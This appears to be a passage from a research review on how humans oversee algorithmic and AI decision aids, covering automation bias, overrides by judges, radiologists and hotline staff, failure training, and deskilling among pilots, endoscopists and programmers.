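For people below a certain risk score, the researchers plotted the share each judge released and the misconduct rate among those released. They then extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100%, where every outcome would be known. The misconduct rate at that point is an estimate for the whole group, including the people whom some judges detained. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line did not have to go far beyond the data. By repeating this at different risk scores, the researchers could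 estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

Without the random assignment, the same data would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm. Even with it, the method measures only the combined effect of a judge's overrides and can't show whether a particular defendant should have been released.

### Correcting a faulty tool and second-guessing a good one

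The hotline staff did well by De-Arteaga and colleagues' measure. They investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those given it by mistake. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of calls whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest.

Investigations partly confirm that staff were right to be worried. Among these underestimated calls, more than half of the families that staff investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% for other investigated calls in the same range. But this check covers only the calls that staff chose to investigate, and social workers also use their judgement to decide whether to offer services.

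When the score was too high, staff showed no such clear pattern outside the highest range. They may have been reluctant to drop a call with a high score, since missing a child in danger is usually worse than making an unnecessary visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but follow those that were too lenient for violent offences. In both places, people corrected errors in one direction more than in the other.

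The bail judges did much worse. Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention. On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had decided whom to release at the judges' own release rates. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the true share for the latter could plausibly be as low as 40%. Angelova and colleagues report the same overall pattern in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

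The algorithm that outperformed the judges was a simple points system based on facts such as a defendant's age and past arrests. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests, or weighted each offence by its cost to society, so a greater concern about serious offences such as violent crime probably wouldn't justify the judges' departures from the algorithm.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies use different standards. A hotline worker does well on De-Arteaga and colleagues' measure if her decisions agree with the tool's corrected score, but a judge who always agreed with the bail algorithm would score zero on Angelova and colleagues' measure, *Δ*. So experienced staff may be able to protect an organisation from a malfunctioning tool even if they can't improve on a working one.

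Experienced staff do not always protect against a tool's errors. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes immigration officers whose tool stopped recommending release in June 2017. Recommendations to detain became much more common, but officers became only slightly more likely to override them. Supervisors also began overruling officers' release decisions more often, which offset some of the increase in overrides. Officers may have taken the change as an instruction to detain more people, whereas staff at the hotline had no reason to think that a family's history was missing because of a policy.

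### Information the AI lacks

People can be right to override an AI when they have relevant information that it lacks, as in Meehl's broken-leg case. At the hotline, this was often information that the tool had misread. Staff could still listen to the caller and open the county's original records, where they could see a family history that the tool had read as zero.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it also mattered that staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and so knew how to interpret the raw records. This is an argument for hands-on experience, but the study did not include newcomers who had always worked with the tool, so it doesn't show whether they would have done as well.

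Staff seem to have compensated for the fault without identifying it. The tool displayed only a score, so they could not see which of its inputs were wrong. A worker who reads the records and decides that a family needs a visit has overseen that case well, but the same fault will affect the next call. She might have needed system knowledge, such as which values the tool was using, to see that it was broken.

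The bail judges also had information that the algorithm did not use. They usually decided before the hearing, using a report that contained the algorithm's inputs and other details such as the defendant's address, race and housing situation. In about 10% of cases, a pretrial officer had also noted an aggravating factor, most often that the defendant seemed to threaten others.

Some judges used such information well. About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and a judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half, which suggests real skill. To find out what the skill consisted of, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into those who very probably did worse than the algorithm and the rest, whom they call high-skill. The high-skill group may include judges who did not beat the algorithm, because the researchers could not identify with confidence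 which individual judges did.

Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used. An employer could not have used override rates alone to tell the groups apart.

The high-skill and low-skill judges differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The high-skill judges did better than this model, so the other information they considered must have helped them. The low-skill judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, much like the clinicians in Goldberg's study. These judges would have been more accurate if they had applied their usual approach to the algorithm's inputs consistently and ignored everything else.

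Low-skill judges gave too much weight to some details, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to the aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. They also overreacted to recent events, detaining more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. This produced no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, low-skill judges placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges placed more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

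Much of this advice would fit on a page, so the better judges' advantage may come partly from explicit knowledge that others could learn. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out, but they did not test whether this works. A judge who knows that an address matters little might still be influenced by last week's violent case.

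Years of experience did not predict which judges were in the high-skill group. The study included only 62 judges, so it could have missed a modest effect. But the result fits Kahneman and Klein's argument that people need feedback to develop expertise, because judges get no feedback on the people they detain.

Police work was the only part of a judge's background that predicted skill, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Angelova and colleagues suggest that police work may accustom people to making fast decisions without considering alternatives. Another possibility is that officers mostly deal with defendants who reoffend and see little of those who return to court. Either way, long experience in a related job didn't teach them to judge which defendants could safely be released.

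### Why experienced people turn down good advice

Experience can make people better at judging advice but less willing to take it. Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, tested this with 154 volunteers from the IT support staff of a large Indian technology company. The volunteers had up to 15 years of experience and spent part of each day resolving requests for help, such as one from a colleague who needed access to a server.

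The company had developed a tool that compared the text of a request with 7,000 sets of instructions and listed the most likely matches. The worker picked one, checked details such as the server's address, and let the tool carry out the instructions. In the experiment, most workers received four problems to solve by hand and nearly identical versions to solve with the tool, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without it.

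Only workers with moderate experience solved significantly more problems with the tool than by hand. The least experienced did worse with it, and the most experienced did about the same either way. Both of these groups often ignored correct suggestions, but apparently for different reasons. The least experienced had trouble telling whether a suggestion was right. The most experienced were the best at judging suggestions, but in interviews they said they were confident in their own understanding of the company's systems and felt strongly responsible for anything that went wrong.

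Allen and Choudhury explain the pattern by two opposing effects of experience. People's ability to judge advice grows quickly in their first years in a job and then levels off, while their aversion to advice keeps growing. Eventually, another year of experience adds more aversion than ability.

But the experiment was a poor test of how useful the veterans' ability is. The organisers made sure the tool's list always included the correct instructions, so rejecting the whole list was always a mistake. At work, a tool will sometimes list only wrong answers, and a veteran who notices can prevent damage. The experiment also measured success by the number of problems solved. A worker who refuses to let software she doesn't understand change a live server scores lower on that measure, but her employer might prefer her caution.

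The company could not assign experience at random either, and it gave senior staff different problems from junior staff. But the same pattern appeared within the middle grade, where everyone's problems came from the same set, so the difference in problems is unlikely to explain the pattern.

Responsibility also affects bail judges. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. This is consistent with the recommendation changing the consequences a judge faces for a decision. If a released defendant commits a crime, for example, the judge may find it easier to defend herself when the algorithm recommended release.

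Elections also seem to affect how willing judges are to override an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the judges had not become better at recognising when the algorithm was right.

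Treating an experienced person's overrides as evidence of what they know is risky. They may reject a recommendation because they see that it is wrong, or because they would be blamed if they followed it and it turned out to be wrong.

### Disagreeing with an AI that gives no reasons

Even a skilled overseer needs some way to investigate a disagreement. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed 40 radiologists in three departments of a US teaching hospital for ten months from January 2019. The departments used AI tools to look for lung and breast cancer and to estimate the age of children's bones. The radiologists formed their own opinions before they looked at the AI's results. The AI's results differed from their opinions in most of the cases the researchers observed, and none of the tools provided reasons for its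 results.

The lung radiologists investigated these disagreements. When the AI marked a spot they had passed over, they changed the contrast, scrolled through neighbouring slices of the scan and looked at the patient's earlier images. One radiologist found three unexpected marks on a scan, checked each one, and accepted two and rejected the third. They regularly changed their diagnoses after such checks, and they felt more confident in their conclusions even when they overruled the AI.

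In the breast department, radiologists usually glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them. They evaluated more than 100 patients on a typical day, spending less than three minutes on each, and the AI often marked harmless scars or calcium deposits that they had already considered. They also ignored the AI when it didn't mark something that worried them, because they would not cancel a biopsy on that basis.

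The bone-age radiologists had more time but less information. They compared a single X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. The AI gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months, which is more precise than the textbook allows. When the AI disagreed with them, they could only look at the same two images again, and they rarely changed their minds.

Neither experience nor attitude seems to explain this. Lebovitz and colleagues found that senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways, and that all three departments were positive about new technology. They suggest that it mattered how much time the radiologists had, how much other evidence they could examine, and whether they thought the AI could see things they missed. A lung specialist who moved to the bone-age department would still be an expert at reading images, but she would have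 no additional image slices to examine.

Better system knowledge might have helped the bone-age radiologists. They wondered aloud whether the AI was relying on the wrist, which some of them considered less informative than the fingers. The underlying algorithm could map the areas that most influenced its answer, but the hospital's version did not include this feature. With such a map, a radiologist who knew which bones matter could have checked whether the AI was using them. The tools date from before 2020, and newer ones may offer more explanation, but Jackson and colleagues' review found that explanations can also lead people to accept wrong advice.

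We can't infer that the lung radiologists made better decisions than the others, because Lebovitz and colleagues recorded how people responded to the AI, not whether their final diagnoses were correct. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back because of a spot the AI had not marked, and a colleague took more images and judged it benign. The AI may have been right, in which case following it would have spared the patient a second visit. To find out how often the AI is right when radiologists override it, the hospital would have to follow its patients for years, including those whose AI-marked spots nobody investigated.

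## Does practice with AI failures prepare overseers better than being told about them?

More knowledge of the system might have helped both the hotline staff and the bone-age radiologists, and a briefing could have supplied some of it. But people don't always act on a warning that an AI makes mistakes. The students in Skitka's flying task knew the aid could be wrong and still usually followed its wrong instructions.

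Overseers may need to see an AI fail before they take the possibility seriously. Psychologists in Berlin tested this by having some trainees experience failures and only warning others about them.

### A life-support system with a fallible aid

In the Berlin experiments, engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The system automatically kept the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits, but occasionally a valve stuck or a sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm and displayed a diagnosis. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the last few minutes. Each reading appeared only when the student clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers knew which readings each student had looked at.

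All participants first spent hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. They also all heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The groups differed only in whether they had seen the aid fail.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 students on ten faults. For half of them, the aid missed two of the ten, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had noticed. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly. Everyone then supervised the system for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth, misdiagnosed the last, and handled the rest correctly.

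At the first miss, 8 of the 10 students who had only the warning (80%) made an omission error, compared with 2 of the 11 who had met misses in training (18%). The students with failure training had already been watching more closely. While the aid reported nothing wrong, they opened about 19 readings a minute, and the others opened about 14.

By the second miss, the gap had almost closed, at 22% and 18%. The warned students seem to have learned about as much from one miss during the test as the others had from two misses in training. The training therefore mainly helped more people catch the first miss. That matters a great deal in intensive care, where a patient may die from the first miss, and much less in a warehouse that can reorder a missing part.

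### Training that covers only one kind of failure

The wrong diagnosis at the end fooled 74% of the students, with little difference between the two groups. Students who had seen the aid miss faults watched the system more closely when the aid was silent, but they did not check its diagnoses any more thoroughly. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the trainees met wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they did not look at more readings when the aid raised no alarm. In both experiments, people became more careful only about the kind of failure they had met.

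This response can be efficient. If an aid detects problems well but diagnoses them poorly, an overseer who distrusts only its diagnoses avoids unnecessary work. But it means a trainer cannot expect one bad experience to make people careful in general. A radiologist who has often seen software mark harmless scars may doubt its marks but still not search more carefully when it marks nothing.

Over the first nine faults, the students who later recognised the wrong diagnosis opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed it. The students who checked more may also have understood the system better, so this difference doesn't prove that more checking would have helped the others recognise the error.

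### One early failure and a long run of good advice

An overseer may work with an AI for months between errors, and a long run of good advice could undo the effect of an early failure. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied this with 88 students and a newer version of the simulation. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses before another wrong one.

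| | Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | After 20 correct ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One early failure reduced commission errors from 20% to 5%. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to seven people. The longer run of good advice had no significant effect, contrary to what the researchers expected. But that run lasted only about two hours, and Manzey and colleagues note that such effects usually develop over months or years in real work.

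The early failure also sharply reduced students' trust in the aid, but trust recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking stayed high throughout, and they opened 97% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the other students. An employer who surveys overseers about their trust in an AI may therefore learn little about how carefully they check it.

The students who had only a warning also did fairly well, with 35 of 44 rejecting the wrong diagnosis. All students had to pass a test of manual fault-finding before taking part, according to *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier report of the same experiment. That may have helped, but it can't be the only factor. Across the research group's experiments, the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from about an eighth to about three-quarters, although the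 tasks were very similar. A warning seems to work much better in some conditions than in others, and the experiments don't show why.

### Looking without seeing

Eleven of the 88 students followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but when the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings showed, four could not answer correctly. Three of the four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. Only one student had noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

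Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It may have been even more common in their first experiment, with different students, because 11 of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every necessary reading. Those who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual.

These students had followed the instruction to cross-check, and a log of their clicks would have shown it. But their checking had become what Ryle calls drill, a habit carried out without judgment. A rule that requires overseers to open the patient's earlier scans before accepting a recommendation could fail in the same way.

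### What physicians learned from 60 patients

Even if a single failure can teach people a lot, overseers may struggle to learn from the failures they meet at work, because many AI errors become visible only as a pattern over many cases. Failures in the Berlin simulation were easy to recognise afterwards. For example, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice such a pattern. In the first of two online experiments, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. Each patient had a label, supposedly from an AI, predicting high or low sensitivity to a new drug. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated how well the drug worked for each type of patient, from 0 to 100.

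The labels were worthless. Whatever the label, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. A drug's effectiveness is the difference between the two rates:

*effectiveness* = *P*(recovery with the drug) − *P*(recovery without it)

The right rating was therefore 50 for both types. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 56% of the "low sensitivity" ones, and their average ratings were 69.5 and 51.

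The physicians' decisions made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "high" patients would recover but only 48% of the "low" ones, because more of the "high" patients got the drug. A physician could see that the drug worked equally well for both types only by comparing treated and untreated patients under each label. The average physician left only about three of the 30 "high" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison.

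In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing. Patients had a 70% chance of recovery with or without it, so the right rating was zero for both types of patient. The physicians rated it 67.6 for "high" patients and 47.2 for "low" ones. They had better evidence this time, because the average physician left 19 of the "low" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover anyway.

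Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users. An average of more than ten years in practice did not protect the physicians. But they could not use their medical knowledge on an invented disease, and the researchers told them nothing about how reliable the AI was. As Vinas and colleagues acknowledge, deferring to the AI can be reasonable in that position, especially for doctors who normally work with tested protocols. The physicians' ratings are harder to defend because they gave them after seeing 60 outcomes.

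The physicians got quick feedback, but it was ambiguous for any one patient. A patient who recovers after taking the drug might have recovered without it, so this kind of experience can strengthen a false belief. Explicit knowledge would probably help more here, because someone doing systemic oversight could see the problem in a table of recoveries by label and treatment if they knew which rows to compare.

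### Courses about AI

Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a trial with physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI-literacy course, the kind that teaches people what AI systems can and cannot do and how to judge their output. They published the plan in *Trust or Verify?* (2025) and the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

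The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half were offered the chatbot's original advice. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, about 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot.

Physicians given the original advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning across all six cases, and those given the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 23 points. So wrong advice still lowered the scores of physicians who had taken a 20-hour course. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether physicians without it would have done worse.

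A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether giving physicians information at the moment of decision helps beyond training alone. It gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on a benchmark and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, although the true benefit could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points.

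The accuracy figure may have helped physicians decide how readily to override the AI, and the lights may have helped them tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. The trial gave physicians both, so it cannot show which one helped. Some physicians may also have followed the light without examining the case, in which case they could miss any mistake that all four models made.

### Does knowing more about AI reduce reliance on it?

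A little knowledge of AI may even make people rely on it more. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. After each answer, participants usually received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on a short quiz, familiarity with the subject, and experience with programming and AI applications.

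People with almost no background in AI were less likely to change their answer after its advice than people with some background. Beyond a certain point, more background went with less switching. The peak of the fitted curve follows from its two coefficients:

*log-odds of switching* = 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*² + other terms

Here *b* is the background score. The curve peaks at *b* = 1.289/(2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. If a person with no background had a 20% chance of switching, an otherwise similar person at the peak would have about a 25% chance. At 0.86, the highest score anyone achieved, the chance would be about 19%.

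The average score was only 0.23, well below the peak, so the curve implies that most people would rely on AI slightly more if they learned a bit more about it. This is a reason to worry about very short courses. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already knew different amounts about AI and did not teach anyone. The upper end of the curve is also less certain because few people knew a lot about AI (only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly). Finally, the curve includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measures how readily people follow an AI, not how well they detect its errors.

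Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, where all students learn about AI. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the others. The cadets also paid more attention to what they were told about the source of the advice. They switched 8.5% of the time when told it had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The others switched 11.7% and 11.4% of the time.

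This suggests that people with some training in AI make more use of a statement about an AI's reliability. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that the cadets' training was the cause. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. Someone who can identify the aircraft has less reason to change an answer, so skill at the task may explain much of the difference in switching. The surveys were also run in different years, 2022 and 2025, and the public became more familiar with AI in between.

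Paying attention to the statement about testing did not help anyone find the errors, because the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. Well-tested systems usually make fewer mistakes in real work, so the cadets' attention to testing would be more useful there.

### What training can and cannot do

Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The evidence supports this if "prevent" means "eliminate". After 20 hours of instruction, physicians were still less accurate when they received flawed advice, and two of the 44 students who had already encountered a wrong diagnosis followed the next one. But the drop from 20% to 5% suggests that experiencing a failure directly can reduce commission errors considerably, at least for a few hours and for the same kind of failure. No comparable experiment shows how much a course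 about AI reduces them.

The case for failure practice also depends on trainees being able to do the task themselves. Every student in the Berlin experiments could find faults without the aid, and the readings were enough to show whether a diagnosis was right. Someone who can't interpret the readings would gain little from a reminder to look at them. Closer checking would probably help less in mammography, where the image may not show whether a diagnosis is right.

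A training programme should therefore teach people to do the check before it shows them AI failures. Bahner and colleagues recommend including failures of every function the AI performs. For a mammogram tool, this means including both cancers it misses and harmless spots it marks. Trainees also need to find out which recommendations were wrong, as the Berlin students did from the experimenter's feedback or the warning light. Some courses already combine instruction with practice. In a pilot described in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits and then did an exercise with a chatbot.

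Such exercises also need correct recommendations. If nearly every recommendation is wrong, trainees can score well by rejecting everything, and may take that habit back to work. Bahner and colleagues measured missed faults and wrong repairs, but not how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, so their results don't show whether failure training leads to more wrong overrides. A trainer would need to count both missed errors and rejections of correct recommendations.

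To keep trainees from looking at readings without taking them in, a trainer could use the Berlin researchers' method and occasionally stop an exercise to ask what the last reading showed. Trainees should also practise the tedious checks. In the first of the two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students with the most automated aid did almost all the checks for simple faults, but for complex faults they often skipped the extra steps of adjusting the system and watching the effect.

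A training programme still needs to brief overseers on the AI's error rate, the inputs it lacks and the cases in which to suspect an error, because practice with failures may not reveal these on its own.

Both the briefing and the exercises need revising when the supplier changes the AI. For example, an old version might often give wrong diagnoses, while a new one diagnoses well but misses more faults. Overseers who trained on the old version may keep checking every diagnosis carefully and pay too little attention when the new one reports no fault.

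## Does overseeing AI weaken the skills that overseeing requires?

The Berlin students had spent hours finding faults by hand just before they had to catch the aid's mistakes, but an overseer at work may not have done the task unaided for years. *Deskilling*, the loss of a skill through disuse after a machine takes over the task, could therefore undo the benefits of an overseer's experience and training.

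Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of this problem. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to, so operators get less practice. But operators still have to take over when the automation can't handle a situation. By then something has usually gone wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than routine manual control requires. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

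Bainbridge expected both manual skill and knowledge to fade. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few adjustments. One who is out of practice may overshoot, as inexperienced operators do, so that the output swings around the target. The operator then can't easily tell whether an odd reading means that the plant is faulty or that a valve was turned too far. Knowledge fades because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge also thought that people come to understand a process only by working with it and seeing the results, so those who learned the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, would remember little of it.

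Bainbridge's paper is an argument with little data of its own, and it combines two problems that need different evidence. Experienced people may lose their skills, and newcomers may never gain them. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) used a Boeing 747 simulator to test how well 16 airline pilots had kept their manual flying skills. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying time, nearly three-quarters of it in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along the planned route.

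The 16 pilots still flew well by hand, though only two said they ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. When they all flew that way during the arrival, they strayed from the assigned course once in 48 opportunities. They missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots seven times in 48, compared with four times on autopilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

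Navigation was much worse. Casner and colleagues took away the computer and had the pilots use radio beacons, a method they had all learned but no longer practised. Nearly all could tune the equipment and fly to the beacon, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and only one pilot made no significant errors.

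The last test was the closest to oversight. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced three faults. The pilots remarked that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases, but many did not go on to find out what. When one altimeter lagged, five pilots never compared it with the others, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Seven of the eleven who compared them also strayed. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

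These pilots were better at noticing a fault than at working out what it was. They knew they were in an experiment, though, and may have been more alert than on a routine flight. Casner and colleagues also had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so some of those tested may always have navigated this badly.

An older experiment gives better evidence of loss. As Casner and colleagues recount, Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the steps and picturing the aircraft's position.

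Those pilots did nothing for four months, whereas an overseer watches a machine do the work. Watching might preserve a skill if the person follows closely. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked their pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts strayed more often from the flight made more navigation errors. The researchers suspect that pilots who stop following the computer's work lose the ability to do it themselves. But inattention can also cause errors at the time, without any loss of skill.

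### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy. Endoscopists search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while software marks suspicious spots on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues, compares colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did without such software before and after their clinics introduced it. Sánchez reports that across 1,443 of these procedures, the share in which the endoscopist found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

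This matters for oversight because an endoscopist who searches less well without the software will probably also miss more of the adenomas that the software fails to mark. People may search less well because they come to rely on the marks to direct their gaze. In an earlier study by Troya and colleagues, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used such software.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the decline. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else at the clinics, such as the workload, may have changed. Sánchez treats the result as a hypothesis to test, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 commentary, also urges caution.

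A Norwegian trial soon tested the idea and found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often each endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
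|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, that group did about as well after using the AI as before, so they seem neither to have learned from it nor to have lost skill. The experienced group's rate did not change significantly either.

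However, the trial does not rule out a real loss of skill. The experienced endoscopists' odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times their odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). At the lower end of that interval, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a decline as Budzyń and colleagues found.

The two studies also measured unaided performance at different times. Budzyń and colleagues measured it while the endoscopists were still using AI for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues measured it after taking the AI away, and they suggest that deskilling may wear off. The last phase of their study could itself have helped the endoscopists recover their skills, because each was supposed to do at least 100 colonoscopies without AI. Most overseers keep their AI, so their situation is closer to the one Budzyń and colleagues studied.

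But a temporary loss does not explain all the findings. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues (2026) in which unaided detection did not decline over the three years after a clinic introduced AI. Endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. These endoscopists seem to have kept using AI for other patients. They also had three years to improve for other reasons, which could have hidden a loss. On this evidence, deskilling in colonoscopy is possible but far from established.

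### Newcomers who never learn the work

The endoscopists in these studies had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before they used the AI, but a newcomer may start with it on the first day. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 opinion piece, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of drafting them. A junior lawyer in that job might never learn to spot a missing clause, but the piece has no data on lawyers, and the experiments so far have been on programmers.

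In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers learn a software library, a collection of ready-made code, with or without an AI assistant. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who used the programming language Python every week but had never used this library. They had 35 minutes to build two features and then took a quiz without AI.

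Those who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who had coded by hand averaged 67%. The AI users finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The score gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code, much as an overseer of AI-written code has to do. The people who coded by hand had run into more errors during the task, and Anthropic suggests that they learned to debug by fixing them.

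People can use AI and still learn. Seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% on the quiz, almost as much as the group without AI. Four who let it write everything averaged 39%, and four who relied on it to fix their problems averaged 24%. People chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came right after the task, so it didn't measure what people would know after a year of working in any of these ways.

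In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer-science students to build a small web game. Half of them had a coding agent that proposed changes directly to their files. These students could accept or reject the agent's work, which makes this study even closer to oversight. The other half had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

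The agent's users finished sooner and with more accurate code, but they did much worse on questions about what was in their own code and how it worked. Everyone then had to add features without the agent. The agent's users did little better than the others, and they did worse once Balepur and colleagues accounted for the better code they started from. Reviewing the agent's changes had evidently taught them less than writing code would have. Students who accepted the changes automatically tended to understand their code least.

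The agent also hid differences in ability. Among students who used the chatbot, those with more background knowledge wrote better code. With the agent, weaker students submitted code as accurate as stronger students' code but understood less of it. A manager who looks only at finished work might therefore promote a junior programmer to oversee an AI without noticing that she can't find its mistakes.

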